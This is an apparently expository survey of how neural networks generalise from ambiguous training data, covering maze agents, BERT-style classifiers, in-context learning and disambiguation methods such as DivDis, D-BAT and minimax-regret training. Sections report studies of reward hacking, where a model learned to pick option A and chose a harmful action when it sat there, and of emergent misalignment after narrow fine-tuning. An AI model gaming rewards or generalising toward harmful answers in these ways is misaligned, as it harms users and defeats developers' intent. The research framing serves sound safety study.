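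Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure agreement between retrained copies. Their indirect evidence comes from a model that predicts an agent's choices using its sequence of training goals but not its seed. On training sequences the model had not seen, its error was 0.153, much closer to the 0.092 of the separate scores than to the 0.368 of the uniform guess. If the seed determined most of an agent's preferences, these predictions should have been much worse. The remaining error could come from differences between seeds or from the model's simplicity, and retraining the same agents would help to separate the two.

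## Language models given ambiguous examples

The maze agents kept some preferences from their earlier training. Language models get far more training before anyone gives them an ambiguous task, because they first learn to predict text from billions or trillions of words. This *pretraining* supplies much of their inductive bias.

A developer can give ambiguous examples to a pretrained model in two ways. *Fine-tuning* continues training on the examples, which changes the model's weights. *In-context learning* puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The same model may generalise differently with the two methods. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on artificial languages in 18 open models in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. A model assigned similar probabilities to strings under both methods while it had only partly learned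 the language, but the probabilities diverged as it improved.

### Preferences that come from pretraining

In early experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 such tasks for RoBERTa, a model often used to classify text. In one task, every "yes" sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the superficial rules, although most of them could learn either kind of rule from unambiguous labels. Only the public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical rules with some regularity.

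The study scores each run from −1 (superficial rule) to 1 (grammatical rule). If the test labels and the model's answers are both evenly divided between yes and no, the score equals 2·ACC − 1, so a score of 0 means 50% accuracy against each rule. A run with that score might mix the two rules or follow a third one, such as labeling long sentences yes. It might also fail to generalize to the test sentences, which have different structures from the training sentences. Warstadt and colleagues tested for this with sentences that have the new structures but on which both rules agree. A run that passes this test could still be mixing the two rules or following a third one.

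Fine-tuning the same pretrained model repeatedly can produce runs that agree on ordinary data and differ elsewhere. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On new examples of the same kind, all the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. If the runs had made errors independently, split evenly between the two wrong labels, they would have agreed only about 72% of the time.

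The runs differed much more on sentence pairs with swapped nouns, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these 100 models, one that used syntax and one that largely ignored word order. This looks like a split between the two candidate solutions, though McCoy and colleagues did not design the training set so that two rules would fit it exactly.

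### Solving the problem or choosing A

More recently, in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) named both candidates in advance and used reinforcement learning for the fine-tuning. They turned maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and always put the correct answer at option A, so "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward on all 1,266 training questions. They trained ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using three seeds, and then tested them on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

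With four options, a model can match neither candidate by choosing a wrong answer other than A. Some models mostly followed one candidate instead. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time, so at most about 1% of its answers could match neither candidate. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, leaving at most 6%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems.

Other models fell between the two candidates. Such a model might combine them by solving easy problems and choosing A on hard ones. If retrained copies divided the problems the same way, the combination would be a reproducible third function, but checking this would require comparing the copies' answers problem by problem.

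Some models also combined the candidates within a single response, writing out reasoning that reached the correct number and then choosing A even though that number was listed under another option. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an automatic check for the correct number found this in about 29% of responses, and a language model acting as judge found it in 43%. After training with shuffled options, the figures were 0.2% and 11%, so the judge's count probably includes some cases unrelated to the shortcut. A test that recorded only the chosen option would classify all these responses as "choose A".

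The preference for A also affected unrelated questions. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time after training with the answer always at A, compared with 24–32% after training with shuffled options. The researchers also asked the model trained with the answer always at A to choose between a harmful action and honest work, sampling its answer 50 times with the options in each order. It chose the harmful action 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. This is only one prompt, but the reversal shows that the model was responding to position.

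### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples that fitted two rules. For example, those labelled 1 might all be positive film reviews and those labelled 0 all negative restaurant reviews. On reviews where the rules conflicted, both versions labelled by sentiment much more often than by the alternatives. On online comments, where the label could depend on toxicity or on another property, such as the religion mentioned, neither version followed one rule clearly more often than the other.

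A prompt can also leave unclear whether the task is to do arithmetic or continue a sequence. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used examples such as 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, where the answers are correct but also form the sequence 1, 2, 3. If the next question is 68 − 60, arithmetic gives 8 and continuing the sequence gives 4.

The preferred rule could change abruptly during pretraining. OLMo3-32B gave the arithmetic answer 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on standard tests was stable. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of answers chosen in advance, so this test could not detect a third answer such as 7.

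Other tests allow answers outside the two candidates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave models examples that consistently followed a false scientific or historical rule, then asked a question about the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer 49.6% of the time, the false rule's answer 40.4% of the time, and neither 10% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the correct answer 12.9% of the time, the false rule's answer 81.9% of the time, and neither 5.2% of the time. Across six recent models, 5% to 10% of answers matched neither.

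The examples in this test support only the false rule, and the model has to supply the true one from its own knowledge, so they are not strictly ambiguous. The main score also leaves out answers that match neither rule, as shape bias does for images. Those answers may be unrelated mistakes, so a researcher looking for a third rule would have to check whether a model gave the same unexpected answers when the examples changed.

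Adding ambiguous examples does not necessarily help a model identify the intended rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts whose examples fitted several rules with prompts whose examples pointed to one. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters were less accurate on the ambiguous prompts, and the gap generally grew with more examples. But accuracy against the intended rule doesn't show which rule the models followed when they were wrong.

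### Emergent misalignment and weird generalisation

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the training examples don't cover. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe Betley and colleagues' finding that training a model to write insecure code can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues use "weird generalization" for a related pattern, in which training on narrow behaviour leads to broader behaviour elsewhere.

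A narrow training set can fit several descriptions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines a model trained on obvious lies. What it learned can be described narrowly, as saying the moon is made of cheese, or broadly, as giving false information. Another model in the study became nationalistic after training on examples about German cities.

The studies of emergent misalignment and weird generalisation show that models can generalise in ways developers did not foresee. They do not show that a model adopts neither of two candidate labellings, because the studies did not specify two candidates in advance. If a developer had named "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" as the candidates beforehand, they might have classified emergent misalignment as the second.

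Some evidence suggests that separately fine-tuned models reach similar internal solutions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found similar directions associated with misalignment in independently fine-tuned models. A direction is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken. Interventions based on one model's direction could suppress misaligned behaviour in another.

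Haseeb and Tahir also looked for shared components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, then ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly each moved the model's activity in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. When they replaced the top five heads' contributions in the financial model with those from the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. Replacing random heads from the same layers left the rate at 55.3%. The effect was smaller in the medical model, where the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% for random heads. These rates come from only nine prompts.

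Models with shared components may still give different answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that the rate of a behaviour in the training domain predicts its rate elsewhere in much the same way across five models, but this finding concerns rates rather than individual answers.

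Other results are less stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reran cases in which successive fine-tunings had strengthened a trait, using new seeds for the later stages. The increase recurred in five of ten attempts for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and in none of ten for another trait. The researchers had chosen these cases because the trait had grown, so it was likely that some reruns would not repeat the increase. They also compared only whether the trait grew, which is a much weaker comparison than agreement on individual answers.

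### Separating sampling from differences between runs

Language models usually choose their words at random according to the probabilities they assign, so even a single run can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two runs give a misaligned answer to a question with probabilities s₁ and s₂. Two samples from a run with probability s agree on whether to misbehave with probability s² + (1 − s)². Subtracting the agreement between runs from the average agreement within each run leaves

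(s₁ − s₂)²

If both probabilities are 0.35, two samples agree 54.5% of the time, whether they come from the same run or different runs. The runs are identical in this respect, but a researcher who took one sample from each might conclude that they had little in common. Taking several samples from each run avoids this mistake. Setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to 0 also removes most of the variation, but then a small difference in probability can change the answer completely.

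Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the training data equally well but was less misaligned elsewhere. They drew 50 or 100 samples per question. The largest difference in misalignment between equally well-fitted runs shrank as they drew more samples, which suggests that much of it was sampling noise. They leave open whether the runs reached one solution or several that all produced misalignment.

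The studies differ in what they repeat and compare:

| Study | Repeated training or prompts | Main comparison | Treatment of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues | Three learning rates per model and task | Score of each run where the rules conflict | Classifier gives one label |
| McCoy and colleagues | 100 seeds | Agreement on ordinary examples; accuracy on new constructions | Classifier gives one label |
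| Si and colleagues | Three sets of prompt examples | Average accuracy where the rules conflict | Temperature 0 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Three seeds | Accuracy and choice of A on shuffled problems | 50 samples for the harmful-choice prompt |
| Wen and colleagues | Four seeds, averaged | Average results at each stage of pretraining | Main tests compare answer probabilities |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several learning-rate schedules | Average alignment scores on unrelated questions | 50 or 100 samples per question |
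| Haseeb and Tahir | One run per training set | Attention heads and misalignment rates | 8 or 16 samples per prompt |

McCoy and colleagues' 93.1% is the most direct measure of agreement in the table, but it applies to ordinary examples, not to inputs where two candidates conflict.

### Runs that share a pretrained model

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model share whatever preferences that model acquired in pretraining, including accidental ones. A hundred such runs can show how much results vary between fine-tuning runs, but they are not independent samples of what language models do with ambiguous data, because they all depend on a single pretraining run.

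The effect on agreement can be calculated for a single test input with two possible labels. Let p be the share of fine-tuning runs from a given pretrained model that choose candidate 1's label. This share can vary from one pretrained model to another. Two runs from the same model agree with probability 1 − 2p + 2p², which averages to 1 − 2E[p] + 2E[p²] over pretrained models. Two runs from separately pretrained models agree with probability 1 − 2E[p] + 2(E[p])². The difference is

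AS (shared pretraining) − AS (separate pretraining) = 2·Var(p)

Shared pretraining therefore raises agreement on average whenever pretrained models differ in their preferences. Suppose every run from half of all pretrained models answers yes, and every run from the other half answers no. Runs from the same model will always agree, but runs from separately pretrained models will agree only half the time. If instead 90% of runs from each model in the first half answer yes, and 30% of runs from each model in the second half do, agreement is 70% with shared pretraining and 52% without it.

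Low agreement between runs is harder to dismiss than high agreement, because runs that share a starting point tend to be more alike. The BERT runs differed widely on swapped nouns even though they started from the same pretrained weights. High agreement might only mean that fine-tuning left the original model's answers unchanged, so researchers should also compare the answers before and after fine-tuning.

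A model's state before fine-tuning affects emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues took snapshots from different stages of OLMo3's pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned, while others became slightly safer. These snapshots all came from the same pretraining process, so separately pretrained models could differ even more.

Features learned in pretraining may help explain why fine-tuning runs resemble one another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that can steer OpenAI's GPT-4o towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, quotations from morally questionable characters activated it most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception and manipulation in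 four open models. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens an existing feature, many runs can reach similar behaviour without each learning it from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome depends only partly on the original model. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Fine-tuning the same model on different training sets also produced different patterns of scores.

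Shared pretraining also makes it easier to match components across models. Haseeb and Tahir could compare attention heads by position because all three of their models started with the same heads. In separately pretrained models, heads in the same position may have unrelated functions, so researchers would have to match the heads by function first or compare the models' behaviour instead.

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained three models from scratch on each of four amounts of text, so their design could separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. A researcher could fine-tune each model with several seeds on the same ambiguous task, then compare answers within and between models on the sentences where the rules conflict. High agreement within each model but low agreement between models would show that the solution shared by a model's fine-tuned versions came from that particular pretrained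 model, not from the ambiguous examples alone.

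## Ways to expose or remove the ambiguity

Retraining can reveal a third function, but it doesn't stop a network from learning one. The most direct remedy is to label some inputs from the disagreement set according to the intended task, then test the model on them or add them to the training set. In the eight-toy example, each labelled test object halves the number of patterns that still fit, so four labels reduce the sixteen patterns to one.

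Developers can test a model with labeled inputs from the disagreement set without guessing what it has learned. If the model is wrong on a share e of that set, m inputs drawn from it at random will reveal no error with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. For a third function halfway between the candidates, e is 0.5, so ten labels miss the problem only about 0.1% of the time. If the learned function differs from the intended task on only 5% of the set, a developer needs 59 labels for a 95% chance of finding an error.

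A few labelled cases can also correct the training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Langosco and colleagues prevented goal misgeneralisation in a version of CoinRun by separating the coin from the end of the level in 2% of the training levels.

These inputs are often hard to find. A developer who hasn't noticed that colour predicts the labels has no particular reason to look for red cubes, and labels can be expensive when only an expert can supply them. Several methods are designed to find informative inputs automatically or to work with fewer labels.

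### Training several heads to differ

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. Their method, DivDis, needs unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used, known as target data. It works as follows:

1. Each head learns to fit the labelled training data.
2. At the same time, training pushes the heads' answers on the target data towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no information about another's.
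3. The developer labels the few target inputs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

The first two steps minimise

Σ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head i and the λs are adjustable weights. L_fit is the usual classification loss on the training labels. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data, which is zero when the answers are independent. L_reg compares how often a head gives each label with an expected frequency, which discourages a head from giving every target input the same label.

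One test used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so bird and background predicted the label equally well. Lee and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, so the model had mostly learned the background. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels.

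This experiment also compared DivDis with two alternatives that label part of the disagreement set. One added the labelled target examples to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. DivDis with four labels did better than either alternative with 128.

Choosing between two ordinary networks trained separately scored much lower, at 36.0%. A smaller experiment, on a problem with three equally predictive cues, suggests why. Separately trained networks all relied on a roughly equal mixture of the three cues, much like the linear classifier that blends two cues. If every run learns the same blend, none is a better choice than the others. The DivDis heads instead diverged towards functions that each relied mainly on one cue.

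### Independent heads on the eight toys

DivDis doesn't require a list of candidate solutions, which helps when the network might learn something unexpected. But its independent heads may not match the two tasks the developer had in mind.

Suppose the target data contain each of the eight toys once, and the network has two heads. "Red" and "round" each give yes to four toys, and both give yes to the two red balls. Since 2/8 = 4/8 × 4/8, their answers are independent. Two other pairs of functions also fit the training labels and are just as independent:

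| Pair | First head also gives yes to | Second head also gives yes to |
|---|---|---|
| The two candidates | both red cubes | both blue balls |
| Two "at least two" rules | large red cube, large blue ball | small red cube, small blue ball |
| Two other third functions | large red cube, small blue ball | small red cube, large blue ball |

In the middle row, the first head follows "at least two of red, round, large" and the second follows "at least two of red, round, small". All three pairs fit the training labels perfectly. In each pair, the two heads have zero mutual information and each outputs yes half the time. The objective therefore has the same value for all three pairs, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

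Labels can expose the failure only if there are enough of them. Suppose the intended task is "red" and the heads have learned the two "at least two" rules. Each head is right about two of the four test objects. A developer who labels one object will find that only one head gets it right, and will keep that one. Labelling all four would show that both heads score 50%. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a single label was enough to pick the better head, but a single label can't show whether that head performs well.

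The result also depends on which toys are in the target data. If the target data contained only the red cubes and blue balls, "red" and "round" would always give opposite answers, so their mutual information would be as high as possible. "Red" and "at least two of red, round, large" would be independent on those four toys, so the objective would favour pairing one candidate with this third function over pairing the two candidates. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a head and its exact opposite rely on the same features.

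*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) later found a similar sensitivity in practice. Methods of this kind can perform much worse when the unlabelled data move away from a mixture that suits the method. The best learning algorithm also depends on the unlabelled data, and training more hypotheses does not solve these problems in practice.

Adding heads helps when there are more cues than heads, but the benefit is limited. Lee and colleagues joined four small pictures into one image so that each picture predicted the label by itself. With four heads, the best head for each cue was 99.4% accurate on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on CIFAR pictures. Guessing would give 50%, and the reported upper bound for the CIFAR pictures was 68.7%, so the network had barely learned that cue. If it had been the intended cue,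 there would have been no good head to select, however many labels were available.

On the much simpler problem of separating points on a plane, 20 linear heads covered the full range of straight boundaries that fitted the training data, including the diagonal one that blends the two cues. A set of heads like this would include a third function as well as the candidates, and labels could then rule out the third function.

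### Maximising disagreement

Other methods do reward disagreement directly. D-BAT (Pagliardini et al., 2022) trains models one after another, and each new model has to fit the training labels but disagree with an earlier model on other data. If the first model trained on the toys had learned "at least two of red, round, large", a second model that disagreed with it on all four test objects would have to follow "at least two of red, round, small". The developer would discover that the labels were ambiguous, but neither model would have learned either candidate rule.

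Gradient descent can't directly train models to disagree more often, because the number of disagreements changes in jumps, so it needs a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two existing losses can fail when there are more than two labels. Even a model that minimises such a loss perfectly, with unlimited data, may disagree less than it could.

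For example, suppose the earlier model gives label y to an input that is half as common in the training data as in the target data. The new model should disagree, because the reward for disagreeing on the target data outweighs the penalty on the training data. One of the faulty losses is lowest when the new model gives y a probability of 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 evenly among the remaining labels. With ten labels, each of the other nine gets only about 7%, so the model still answers y. With two labels, the other label gets 2/3, so the model correctly disagrees.

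Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of y, and give a proof that it is sound for any number of labels. But in the example, their loss is also lowest at p = 1/3, no matter how the model divides the remaining probability. An even division would again leave y as the answer, so the guarantee seems to need a further condition when there are more than two labels. The new loss still worked better in practice, finding the most disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of models and changes in the data.

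This flaw matters less for strictly ambiguous training sets. All the losses are sound with two labels. With more labels, the failure affects only inputs that can occur in both the training and the target data. Inputs from the disagreement set never occur in training, so the best value of p for them is zero under all of these losses, and the new model disagrees.

### Training agents where they fall furthest short

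For agents, a developer can search during training for situations that expose the ambiguity. An agent's *regret* in a level is the highest expected reward any policy could earn there minus the expected reward the agent earns. Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, whereas *minimax-regret* training minimises the agent's regret on whichever mixture makes it largest.

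The difference between training on average reward and training on high-regret levels matters when levels that separate two goals are rare. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and only one training level in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner may earn nothing in that level, but this lowers its average reward by at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best average could return this agent. Its regret in the rare level is 1, however, so a search for high regret would select that level repeatedly.

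Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its expected reward on any mixture of the available levels is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee holds whatever goal the agent might otherwise have learned, and nobody has to name that goal or identify the levels that expose it. A third goal that caused large losses in some available level would produce high regret there, as a known substitute would.

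The researchers had to approximate the search. One method stored levels with high estimated regret and replayed them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also randomly edited the levels. They compared both methods with standard training in mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, mazes where it was usually on a dish, and mazes with keys and chests.

In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, standard training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. All the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so at even lower shares. Standard training also needed about 10% in the keys and chests task, but only 1% in the dish task. The strongest regret-based method, ACCEL with exact calculations of regret, was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

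The methods failed when the search couldn't find levels that separated the goals. Replay can only reuse levels the search has already found, and the edits in the main experiments didn't turn ordinary levels into separating ones. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even if the original mixture contained no separating levels.

Estimating regret was also a problem. Without an exact calculation, the methods subtracted the agent's recent average reward in a level from the highest reward it had ever earned there. If a level contains three chests and the agent has always opened exactly one, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is the reward for the other two chests. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training, because agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few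 chests.

Minimax-regret training still needs labels for the disagreement set, and the reward function supplies them. The simulator must be able to produce the separating levels, and the reward must be correct in them. When such a reward is available, the developer doesn't have to work out which levels to include, because the search finds them. A developer who can already produce those levels may not need the search. In all three tasks, making them 10% of the training mixture was enough, without estimating regret.

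### Asking for a label or giving several

An older proposal, *inductive ambiguity identification*, is for the learner to notice the ambiguity and ask about it. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with an old fable about a network trained to detect tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine. A person looking at the same photographs might have asked which difference mattered, or drawn a tank under clouds and asked about it.

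The learner has to detect that a quite different rule would also fit. Asking about borderline cases of the rule already learned would not be enough. A network that had learned to classify by brightness might show the user meaningless patterns of medium brightness. The user would answer "not a tank" each time, and the network would learn that tanks require very bright pictures. One approach suggested on Arbital is to block the rule already learned and see whether the system can learn another, which is close to what D-BAT does.

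How well this works depends on the *hypothesis class*, the set of rules that the learner considers possible. Suppose a learner keeps every rule in its class that fits the labels so far, answers when all of them agree, and otherwise withholds its answer and asks for a label. For the toys, the number of labels it needs depends on the class:

| Rules considered | Labels needed | Result if the intended rule is "at least two of red, round, large" |
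|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "round" | 1 | learns a wrong rule |
| Those two and both "at least two" rules | 2 | learns the intended rule |
| All sixteen patterns | 4 | learns the intended rule |

In the top row, the learner might query the large red cube and get the label yes. It would then discard "round", keep "red" and confidently misclassify the small red cube. With all sixteen patterns, the remaining rules always split evenly between yes and no on each unlabelled object. The learner therefore has to query all four objects, which takes as many labels as labelling the whole disagreement set.

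Another option is to give more than one answer. Kosoy (2026), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a learner that predicts a set of labels for each input and then sees one actual label. If the learner predicts the set α, the actual label is y, and the true rule h* allows the set h*(x) for input x, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The prediction must include the actual label and exclude any label that the true rule forbids. For example, several emojis might suit a message, and a good prediction would include the one the user picks but no unsuitable ones.

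Under this formula, a learner that gives both answers whenever it is unsure still makes mistakes. If the intended rule is "red", the only correct prediction for a red cube is yes, so predicting both yes and no is a mistake. Kosoy calls this an underconfidence mistake, and calls leaving out the actual label an overconfidence mistake. The formula is designed for situations where several labels are acceptable, whereas the developer of the toy classifier wants one particular label.

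Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N inputs stays below a fixed limit, grows like √N or grows in proportion to N, depending on the hypothesis class. For a finite class of n rules, this learner makes at most n − 1 mistakes, and Kosoy gives a class that reaches this limit. If each rule allows only one label per input, the limit is log₂ n. With 1,024 rules, the limits are 1,023 and 10 mistakes, so allowing several correct labels can make learning much harder.

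All these results assume that the true rule is in the class and that the learner sees an actual label after every prediction, which in a classification project could mean labelling every input. Kosoy's bounds therefore limit the number of mistakes, not the number of labels. They apply to learners that explicitly track a class of rules, and don't automatically apply to a neural network trained by gradient descent.

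### Forecasting the rule from attention patterns

A developer might also try to predict a model's behaviour on the disagreement set from how it processes ordinary inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tries this with the transformers trained on brackets. An attention head gives each earlier symbol a weight when it gathers information, and the paper examines these weights at the end of each string, where the model makes its decision.

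They looked for heads whose weights separated positions where the running count of brackets had fallen below zero, which breaks the nesting rule, from positions where it had not. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position. They predicted that a model with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule on the test strings.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head rejected more than half of the test strings, as a model following the nesting rule would. The forecast identified 68% of the models that rejected more than half. For the models that turned statements into questions, a similar forecast was correct for 76% of the models it predicted would follow the hierarchical rule, and it identified 85% of the models that did follow it.

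Part of this success came from depth and weight decay, which also affect the rule a model learns. To separate the effects, the researchers measured how often a predictor ranked a random model from the nesting cluster above a random model outside it, where 50% is chance:

| Predictor | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying heads | 85% | 73% |
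| General attention statistics | 88% | 75% |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 95% | 54% |

The training settings were the best predictor when the researchers had already seen other models with the same settings. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the attention patterns still helped. The general statistics did not require knowing what a nesting violation is, though the researchers still had to fit them to models whose behaviour they knew.

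An attention pattern can predict that a model will follow a rule without causing it to do so. To test for this, the researchers replaced every head's attention weights with equal ones. Models with heads that consistently concentrated on violations followed the nesting rule less after the change, so those heads seem to have supported it. Other models had *sign-matching* heads, which concentrate on violations only when the count is negative at the end of the string. These models followed the nesting rule more after the change, even though having such heads had predicted that a model would follow it.

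That reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as in the forecast, removing either type tended to weaken nesting. On the test strings, a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings concentrated on violations instead, which may explain part of the difference. In the question task, removing the predictive heads had almost no effect, so there too, heads that were useful for prediction did not necessarily cause the behaviour they predicted.

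The forecast can't identify a third rule that nobody has thought of. None of the one-layer models had a qualifying head, which correctly suggests that they hadn't learned nesting but doesn't distinguish the models that counted brackets from the 18 that judged by the first symbol. The first-symbol models reject about 55% of the test strings, so the 50% cut-off would have classed them as following nesting if the researchers had included them.

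Validating the method also required hundreds of trained models whose behavior on the disagreement set was known. Running the model on test strings is far simpler for a developer who can produce them. It requires no new human labels, because both rules are known and the answers can be computed from them. The developer might also notice a first-symbol rule by looking at individual answers. Attention patterns are most useful when the developer can't produce inputs from the disagreement set but has studied similar models for which such inputs were available.
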